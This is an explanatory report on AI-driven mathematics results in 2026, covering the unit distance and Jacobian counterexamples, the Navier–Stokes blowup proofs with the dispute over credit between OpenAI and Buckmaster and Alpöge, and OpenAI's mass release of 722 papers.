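In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) recall that in 1982 Erdős offered $300 for an answer and later raised the prize to $500. Thomas Bloom included the problem in a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, in response to people who had concluded from earlier AI solutions that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within five weeks.

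### How the refutation works

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had refuted the conjecture. The company had built the model for general reasoning and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The blog Computational Complexity noted that the paper lists OpenAI as its only author, although Lijie Chen ran the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof.

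The argument starts from Erdős's grid, whose points can represent complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. After rescaling, two points are one unit apart when they differ by a number of size 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. The model replaced these numbers with numbers from larger systems called number fields. The whole numbers of such a system form a grid in many dimensions, and projecting part of that grid onto a plane gives the points. If many steps in the larger grid have a projection of length 1, each projected point has many neighbours one unit away.

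Some made-up figures show why the extra dimensions help. Suppose the system numbered f gives at most 100^f points, and a typical point has at least 2^f neighbours one unit away. Since 2 is about 100^0.15, a typical point has at least about n^0.15 neighbours, where n is the number of points, so there are at least roughly n^1.15 pairs. The exponent stays at 1.15 however large f becomes. In Erdős's grid, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

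Number fields usually become more complicated as the dimension rises, which can cancel the gain. Golod and Shafarevich had found infinite sequences of fields in which the complication grows at a controlled rate. Later mathematicians showed how to make chosen primes split into as many factors as possible throughout such a sequence, and those factors supply the numbers of size 1.

Will Sawin, who worked on the *Remarks* with Alon and Bloom, explains why this was easy to miss. For any fixed number field, as the number of points grows, the main part of the count is the same as for Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a different field would help, let alone a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited dimension. He considered letting the dimension rise, but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions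 are hard to follow and often fail.

Most people had also tried to prove the conjecture, since Erdős believed it. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who studied the model's counterexample would have found it themselves if they had spent as long looking for one together. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Her view is hard to test because the experts already knew a counterexample existed. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

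### How specialists checked and rewrote it

Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check the argument, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote what they call a "digested" version, a few pages long. Digestion has become the usual word for understanding, simplifying and explaining an existing proof.

The model had used many primes, so it had to balance their number carefully against the complexity of the fields. Sawin saw that a single prime is enough if the construction uses high powers of it. Victor Wang suggested a simpler sequence of fields. With one convenient choice of fields, the new version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That refutes the conjecture, but the extra factor does not reach 2 until n has almost 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

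*An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the exponent to 1.014. According to the online table of known bounds *Erdős unit distance exponent*, people on mathematics forums had raised it to about 1.036 within a week of the announcement, partly with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but nobody had yet verified those improvements. Sawin also showed that this method cannot go beyond about 1.243, which is below the upper limit of 4/3.

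The nine mathematicians admired the result to different degrees. Alon called it an outstanding achievement. Litt said it was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting for its own sake. Bloom asked whether people now understood discrete geometry better and gave "a moderated yes". The construction shows that number theory is more useful in the subject than anyone suspected, but it introduces no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also acknowledged in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

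Timothy Gowers first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture, in which case "it might be all over for mathematicians very soon". He was relieved the next morning to learn that AI had found a counterexample. To explain his relief, he proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", followed by hints to generalise Erdős's grid and to use fields of increasing dimension with primes of limited size. He guessed that this list was fairly short, and that a related theorem of Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a much longer one. He was not confident that the difference would last, and expected AI soon to solve many problems that nobody could explain away as easier than they had looked.

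Wood was concerned that the announcement did not include the number of times AI had wrongly claimed a proof, and that the model's paper did not cite closely related earlier work. Mathematicians would assume that a person who omitted such citations had found the ideas independently, but a language model has in some sense already been exposed to the whole literature. Wang asked whether mathematicians who post papers freely online had agreed to let AI companies use them to produce headline results.

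Software took another month to check the whole proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Mathlib, described this in a July post, quoted at length in skybrian's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. By 26 May the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the argument in Lean, except for a deep theorem of number theory that takes more than 100 pages to prove. A year earlier, Buzzard had thought formalizing the theory behind that theorem was a fantasy. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formal proof, which the company's model Sol had written under his direction. The proof reached 1.2 million lines in three weeks, whereas Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million.

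Morrison had set the formal statement as a public challenge in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. The statement is that there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for every N, some set of n ≥ N points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the counterexample online on 19 July. It fits on three lines, and anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check it.

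The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). Each map has a Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. Near any point where the determinant is not zero, the map sends different points to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map sends different points to different places however far apart they are, and has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

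In one variable this is easy, because only straight-line functions ax + b have a constant nonzero derivative. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Ludwig Kraus proposed a version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave the conjecture its current form in 1939. Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

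y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

To find the determinant, differentiate each coordinate with respect to x, y and z and arrange the nine results in a square. Where x and y are both 0, the rows are (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is 1 × (3z × 0 − 1 × 2) = −2. The general calculation is tedious by hand, but a free algebra program such as SymPy does it at once:

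```
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
u = 1 + x*y
F = Matrix([u**3*z + y**2*u*(4 + 3*x*y),
            y + 3*x*u**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4 + 3*x*y),
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The program prints −2, with no x, y or z left in the answer. So the map meets the condition in the conjecture.

The last step is to find two points with the same image. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of its image is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. So this point also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Because different points have the same image, the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false.

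The same map refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because it can leave any extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, which takes its title from Alpöge's post, mathematicians have confirmed that case for polynomials up to degree 100.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle within about a day, and others checked it in Lean. Their paper on the Isabelle check, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. This leaves open how much guidance the model had, so the result is less clearly autonomous than the one on the unit distance problem.

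### Where the map comes from

The calculation proves the result but does not show why such a map should exist. The Jacobian determinant of three polynomials of degree 7 can have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term must be zero. The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

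Tao posted an explanation two days after the announcement, based on other people's geometric accounts. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from t − 1 and t² − 5t + 6, from t − 2 and t² − 4t + 3, or from t − 3 and t² − 3t + 2, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the factors change only slightly, their roots move only slightly, so one can still tell from the product which root belongs to the linear factor. One more condition fixes how the two factors are scaled. Multiplication then has an inverse near each pair of factors but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

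The inputs still have to fill ordinary three-dimensional space after a polynomial change of variables. They do if one of the two middle coefficients of the cubic is fixed at 1. Tao verified this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Other mathematicians extended the result just as quickly. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. Gao then constructs new counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps that send as many typical points as desired to the same point. In September, van den Essen (2026), who had published a book on the conjecture in 2000, described a simpler way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.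 At least in this case, an AI result gave specialists more to do, partly because the counterexample was short enough to study by hand.

### Other results that summer

Earlier in July, Buzzard had received a 12-page counterexample to a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years before. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining any element with itself four times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same rule holds for group schemes, which are roughly groups defined by polynomial equations. Sol found a group scheme of order 4 that breaks the rule. Buzzard refused to read an AI-written argument and asked for a Lean proof, which Claude Fable produced within four hours. He checked the statement and ran the 1,076 lines in less than five minutes. A colleague told him that such an easy answer showed that people had not spent enough time on the question, though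 Buzzard himself had once worked hard on it for a week.

Another mathematician used ChatGPT to refute the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, about flows through networks, which had been open for about 30 years. He had spent many weeks trying both to prove and to disprove it himself, and remarked that counterexamples to old conjectures were becoming a meme.

Companies also announced results in batches. In May Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems by a system called AlphaProof Nexus, according to a history of Lean by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language. In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next family of models, had "solved ten major open problems", and provided Lean certificates. The certificates settle whether its proofs are correct, but neither company's count shows how hard or important the problems were.

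### The congress in Philadelphia

The International Congress of Mathematicians, the subject's most prestigious conference, met in Philadelphia in late July, days after Alpöge's post. Tsimerman received a Fields Medal there. At a press conference for prize winners on 23 July, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he wanted to use the publicity to direct people into AI safety. He was confident that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, and doubted the profession would continue in its present form. He advised students to keep learning and to engage with AI, because nobody knew how the world would turn out.

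Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who had also just won a Fields Medal, disagreed. He expected mathematicians to supply new theories and ideas while AI worked out technical details. He thought they would redefine what counted as a technical detail as AI improved, and would still enjoy the subject. Jordan Ellenberg had similarly suggested in a 2014 book that people would reclassify whatever research machines took over as "computation". Such reclassification has worked before, but it makes Deng's forecast hard to refute, because anything AI learns to do can be called a technical detail afterwards. The forecast also assumes that something will always be left for people to do.

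In a public lecture, Tao said that mathematicians have many goals and had rarely needed to choose between them, because solving a hard problem also deepened understanding and brought together the people working on it. AI can now advance one of these goals while harming the others. He thought the field was very close to having a major result that software had verified and no person could explain, and he urged mathematicians to state more clearly what they valued. The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a 2025 conference, had begun to do so.

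Understanding AI's reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the congress, from incoming graduate students to leading professors, and was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work. They most often used AI to find techniques in unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, no longer had to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether it was relevant. He also had AI fill gaps in proofs, but only after he had decided what the project was about and which methods to use. Jeremy Avigad said that people felt less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proved theorems itself, and that early-career mathematicians were generally more anxious.

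Two people warned the reporter that funding could fall if politicians believed machines could do the work, even if AI replaced no one. A recent White House report had argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

Many of those interviewed expected, like Deng, that AI would assist mathematicians without replacing them. Several thought it would not be good at "theory-building", the invention of new definitions and frameworks. That summer's results were compatible with this view, since the best-known ones were counterexamples to conjectures that people had already stated precisely. Tsimerman was unconvinced. He recalled people saying that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it might win contests but would never do research. Greg Burnham, who tests AI systems at the research group Epoch AI, thought the evidence so far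 fitted either outcome, but that mathematicians tended to judge current systems without considering how fast they were improving.

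## The Navier–Stokes result and the dispute over credit, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, about six weeks after the congress in Philadelphia, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Only Perelman had solved a Millennium Prize problem before. About twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, had released closely related results. Buckmaster also published a statement about his dealings with OpenAI, and mathematicians were soon arguing about credit as much as about the mathematics.

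### The versions of the problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every point of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force such as gravity. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right, the pressure term pushes fluid towards lower pressure, and the friction term evens out differences in velocity. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Euler equations leave out the friction term.

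The question is whether a fluid's velocity, if it starts smooth, stays smooth forever, or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity. Smooth means that neither the velocity nor any of its derivatives has jumps or kinks. Real fluids are made of molecules and cannot blow up, so a blowup would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a weaker sense, but he did not prove that they remain smooth.

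Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem in 2000. It contains four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. In statements A and B, a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). In statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown in those same two settings. A and C could both be true, because a flow might break down only when a force acts on it. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out when they wrote down the problem because they assumed it would make no difference.

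### Amplifying finer waves with coarser ones

If you can choose the force, you can make any flow satisfy the equations. You pick a flow, calculate how far it is from satisfying them, and use the difference as the force f. The difficulty is that f usually becomes infinite when the flow does.

A single changing number x illustrates this. Let x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If the equation is x′ = −x + f, the force f has to be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite. If the equation is x′ = x² + f, then x′ and x² both equal 1/(1 − t)², so f is zero. A blowup with a smooth force needs similar cancellation throughout the fluid.

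Most researchers looked for a blowup with computers. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found strong signs of one. A later proof put strict limits on the computer's errors, but it relied on the cylinder's wall, which the Millennium problem does not have. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in his 2021 doctoral thesis, instead used methods that need no computer. He continued this work in Madrid with his adviser, Diego Córdoba.

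Tao (2026) explains their strategy in general terms in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. For an equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force, the construction starts with a smooth, coarse flow u₁ and the force it needs. Shortly before the planned blowup, it adds a much finer wave u₂, chosen so that N(u₁ + u₂) is almost the same as N(u₁), which means the wave needs hardly any extra force. The coarse flow amplifies the wave exponentially, while the wave has little effect on the coarse flow. Once the wave is strong enough, it amplifies a still finer one. Infinitely many of these rounds within a finite time produce the blowup.

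Each round also adds a small ripple to the force. For the total force to be smooth, the heights of the ripples must fall faster than every power of 1/k, where k is the frequency. A ripple of height a has a slope of about ak and a second derivative of about ak². If the heights are k^(−3/2), then at a frequency of one million the height is a billionth and the slope a thousandth, but the second derivative is a thousand and keeps growing in later rounds, so the total force is not smooth. In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved a blowup for the Euler equations with a force of roughly this degree of smoothness.

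They later managed this for a simpler equation describing fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant of the method that also worked for the Boussinesq equations, where differences in density drive the flow, and for the Euler equations in three dimensions. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex throughout. They believed they had also found a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but held it back because Lean had not finished checking it. Buckmaster wrote that the basic idea had come neither from them nor from a language model, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for this work.

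### What OpenAI proved

OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), starts with a fluid at rest. For any positive viscosity, it constructs a smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited time, that makes the fluid's speed grow without bound as time approaches 1. The total energy remains bounded. This proves statement C, and a small change to the construction proves D.

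The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner. When the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius and height of its core each shrink by a factor of about 100, and the speed rises by a factor of about 100. The core's volume therefore shrinks by a factor of about a million. Energy is proportional to volume times the square of the speed, so the core's energy falls by a factor of about 100 even though the speed approaches infinity.

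In a ring around the core, where the vortex joins calmer fluid, the required force would still become infinite. The proof adds short pulses there. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the main flow amplifies it, and friction eventually damps it. The pulses redistribute momentum within the fluid, cancelling the infinite part of the force and leaving a smooth force.

OpenAI's agents also proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. This result is stronger than a blowup with a smooth force, because zero is a smooth force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* builds the flow from a sequence of localised waves, each amplifying the next.

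Specialists then questioned whether OpenAI had solved the right version of Navier–Stokes. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that on 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". Córdoba defended the forced version because every known fluid is subject to some outside force, although the force OpenAI used is unlike any in nature. Howlett calls the forced version a loophole, though Fefferman had listed it as an option 26 years earlier.

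### The unforced proofs of November

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao writes that the proof follows one of the routes that specialists had expected to work. A computer finds an approximate flow that keeps repeating its pattern at smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. A simpler argument of this kind shows that x² = 2 has an exact solution between 1.414 and 1.415, because the square of 1.414 is slightly below 2 and that of 1.415 is slightly above.

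This is closer to the computer-based tradition than to the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had taken a similar approach to the Euler equations. In early September, Tao drew attention to their promising candidate for an unforced Euler blowup. They had used AI only for secondary tasks and did not yet have a full proof.

Tao reported that the November Navier–Stokes proof came with a Lean formalization and had a clear strategy, but that the paper needed more work. The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the 79-page paper relied on a numerical calculation that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released. On the same day as the Navier–Stokes proof, the pair also released an unforced Euler proof with Matei Coiculescu, which Tao considered the better digested of the two.

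| Equations | Outside force | Who proved a blowup | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November |

### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from Buckmaster's statement, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Quanta Magazine's report. The accounts almost entirely agree on the order of events but differ sharply about what people meant.

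| Date | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster obtain the Boussinesq and Euler blowups with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the Euler proof in Lean and start to rewrite it | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts to train a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and tries the model on all the open ones | OpenAI |
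| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The model's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair; Buckmaster speaks to its staff twice | Both |
| 7 September | Just before midnight, Buckmaster announces three results | Quanta Magazine |
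| 8 September | OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |

The rumour was wrong, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved any Millennium problem. OpenAI says it learned this only on 6 September. In his email of 3 September, Buckmaster wrote that he and Alpöge were working together privately, without their employers, and would soon post their work. The reply asked for details "to avoid competing here" and offered computing power. The text Buckmaster quotes does not mention that OpenAI had begun its own attempt two days earlier.

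### The two accounts of 6 September

Buckmaster says that two OpenAI researchers, one of them Sébastien Bubeck, made him two proposals. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result in this way, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He turned down both proposals.

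TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's version. Bubeck says he approached the pair with good intentions, and in his first message to Alpöge he offered them "all the academic accolades" for the result. He acknowledges saying that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, but says that he was talking about a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He describes the call as hostile and says Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he took it back at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck and the rest of the team had acted with integrity.

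The two accounts differ less on authorship than the headlines suggested. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that both proposals required dropping Alpöge, but according to Buckmaster's statement, only the second would have had him write a paper alone, about OpenAI's result. The two men disagree about whether the remark on his career was a threat, and nobody outside the call can settle that.

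### Priority and unpublished ideas

OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler result, and Buckmaster did not claim the Navier–Stokes theorem. Both teams drew on earlier work, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the problem themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

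The harder question is whether OpenAI benefited from Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work. Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into Codex. When he asked whether the model had trained on them, he got no answer. He was also suspicious because OpenAI had included an external force in the equations, an approach almost nobody else was working on. He did not think a model given only the problem statement would choose that approach within days. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

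OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system, including through training. Both statements can be true, because older prompts might have had some effect. If the firmer denial is true, the model cannot have learned the Euler proof from Codex, since the pair found it only in mid-August.

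The choice of a forced blowup is weak evidence that OpenAI used private material. The official problem statement offers C and D alongside A and B, and OpenAI says it gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method. TNW suggests that better evidence would come from the agents' logs and the terms of the accounts the pair used. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but personal ChatGPT users have to opt out.

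OpenAI also failed to give enough credit to ideas that were already public. The historical section of its first Navier–Stokes paper did not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name, asked whether anyone at OpenAI had thought to prompt the model for a literature review. By 10 September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) pointed readers to the paper's citations of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, which OpenAI had apparently added after the first version.

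A second complaint came from Andreas Thom. He and Gábor Kun had discussed Gromov's question about sofic groups (groups that finite permutations can approximate) with ChatGPT. OpenAI's Astra later answered the question in one of the ten results OpenAI announced in August, and Thom and Kun suspect that it had learned from their conversations. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, sees a pattern in the two complaints. Neither has been proved, so they show mainly that researchers cannot tell what happens to unpublished work they give to a company's model.

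### Early release

Buckmaster told OpenAI on 3 September that he wanted people to read a proper mathematical argument first, and had decided against rushing out a Lean certificate with a rough paper. Four days later he released three rough papers. He apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". He and Alpöge would have liked to spend weeks rewriting the proofs, but were under pressure from OpenAI.

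OpenAI says it contacted the pair to arrange a joint release, and it did offer to let them post first, but with only a day's head start. Lean made such a fast release possible because the pair could show that their theorem was correct before anyone could comfortably read the proof.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge still felt pressure to publish quickly. According to Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, Buckmaster said their new paper was unpolished because they could not risk waiting "after last time". In their hurry, they had also left out the numerical certificate, which they planned to release soon.

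### What "the model did it" means

Bubeck wrote to Alpöge that the proof was made "with very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on it, had tried the model on easier problems first, and had used Codex to write the prompt they showed him.

In its announcement, OpenAI confirmed much of this. Staff gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. After about 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the best insights and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text). Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several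 million dollars, while company representatives told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million.

None of these steps required a person to supply an idea about fluids. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. If that is right, the result is autonomous in the usual sense. "Very little human input" is still a poor description of the project, because people decided which problems got computing power and when to move it.

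Altman confirmed that online rumours of a success at Anthropic had prompted OpenAI's attempt. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote. A reader of Computational Complexity argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems current tools can solve, and that OpenAI would not have spent so much on a problem where people had made no progress. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems, which counts somewhat against this argument, but it solved the one where specialists had recently found a promising route.

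### Who may sign

OpenAI signed the paper as a company, as it had with the unit distance proof in May. The European Mathematical Society noted that the paper nevertheless acknowledged that mathematicians and models had worked together. It said the community would have to settle how authorship and credit work in such cases, and was also concerned that only OpenAI could use the model.

OpenAI's second proposal would have made Buckmaster the author of a proof that he had neither found nor, at that point, seen. There is a case for this, since a specialist who digests a machine's proof does real work and readers need someone who can answer questions about it. But naming him as the author would have suggested that he discovered the result, and it would have left out Alpöge, his partner in the work that prompted OpenAI's attempt.

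Bubeck objected that Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, should not be an author of OpenAI's work, and that the pair had used Anthropic's internal models. Buckmaster insists that the collaboration was personal and that neither employer was officially involved. Access to an unreleased model makes it hard to separate personal work from work for an employer. The prize money was not in dispute because OpenAI did not intend to claim it.

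### Whether an answer can spoil a problem

On 3 September, before either team had announced anything, Tao warned that AI might solve the Navier–Stokes problem in a way that spoiled it as a source of further progress. He pointed out that the answer has little direct practical value, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work. Mathematicians wanted the problem solved mainly for the ideas they expected to find along the way. Until recently, Tao had thought it could become one of the best examples of AI helping people both solve a problem and prepare the next advances.

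Readers of Computational Complexity argued about the same point after the announcement. One asked whether Perelman had advanced science or had only solved a problem. Another replied that Perelman had introduced techniques that other mathematicians later used.

So far, OpenAI's proof has not ended work on the equations. Within ten days, three mathematicians proved a theorem about the limits of its method, and a new proof of the unforced version appeared in November. But the September result left open the version that most specialists cared about, so it was an easy test of Tao's warning. The November proof is a harder test, since it leaves them much less to look for.

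On 8 September Tao (2026) added a second concern, that promising problems had become the scarce resource and even a rumour about someone's work could now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first. Companies do not publish their failures, so researchers cannot tell which problems are still safe to work on slowly. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Some people were already urging this, including a reader of Computational Complexity who told colleagues to immediately stop giving their ideas to the companies' models.

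## Hundreds of results released at once, October 2026

In September, Tao worried that good open problems were becoming scarce. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on several hundred open problems. One paper proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that few number theorists had expected to be proved separately from the full hypothesis. OpenAI withdrew three of the other papers the next day.

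### What OpenAI released

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the papers concern 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results. The difference probably comes from OpenAI's numbering. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted the papers into 372 groups, but the group numbers go higher. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of 38 groups, includes one numbered 376, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from 7 October, skips 123. If the last group is number 377 and OpenAI left five numbers unused, both totals make sense.

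OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the company claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly six per 100 problems tried. Tao and Wood had complained that announcements about AI left out the failures, but this time OpenAI at least published the number of attempts.

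*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000 per result, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had cost several million dollars. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

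About 42 percent of the 372 main results, or about 156, had Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's notes, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a lower figure, about a third, perhaps because OpenAI kept adding formal proofs after the release. OpenAI warned in its notes that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

One of the results with a Lean proof is that five colours are not enough to colour every point of the plane if points one unit apart must have different colours. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough, so the minimum is six or seven. Another is a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, compared with about n³ for the method taught in schools.

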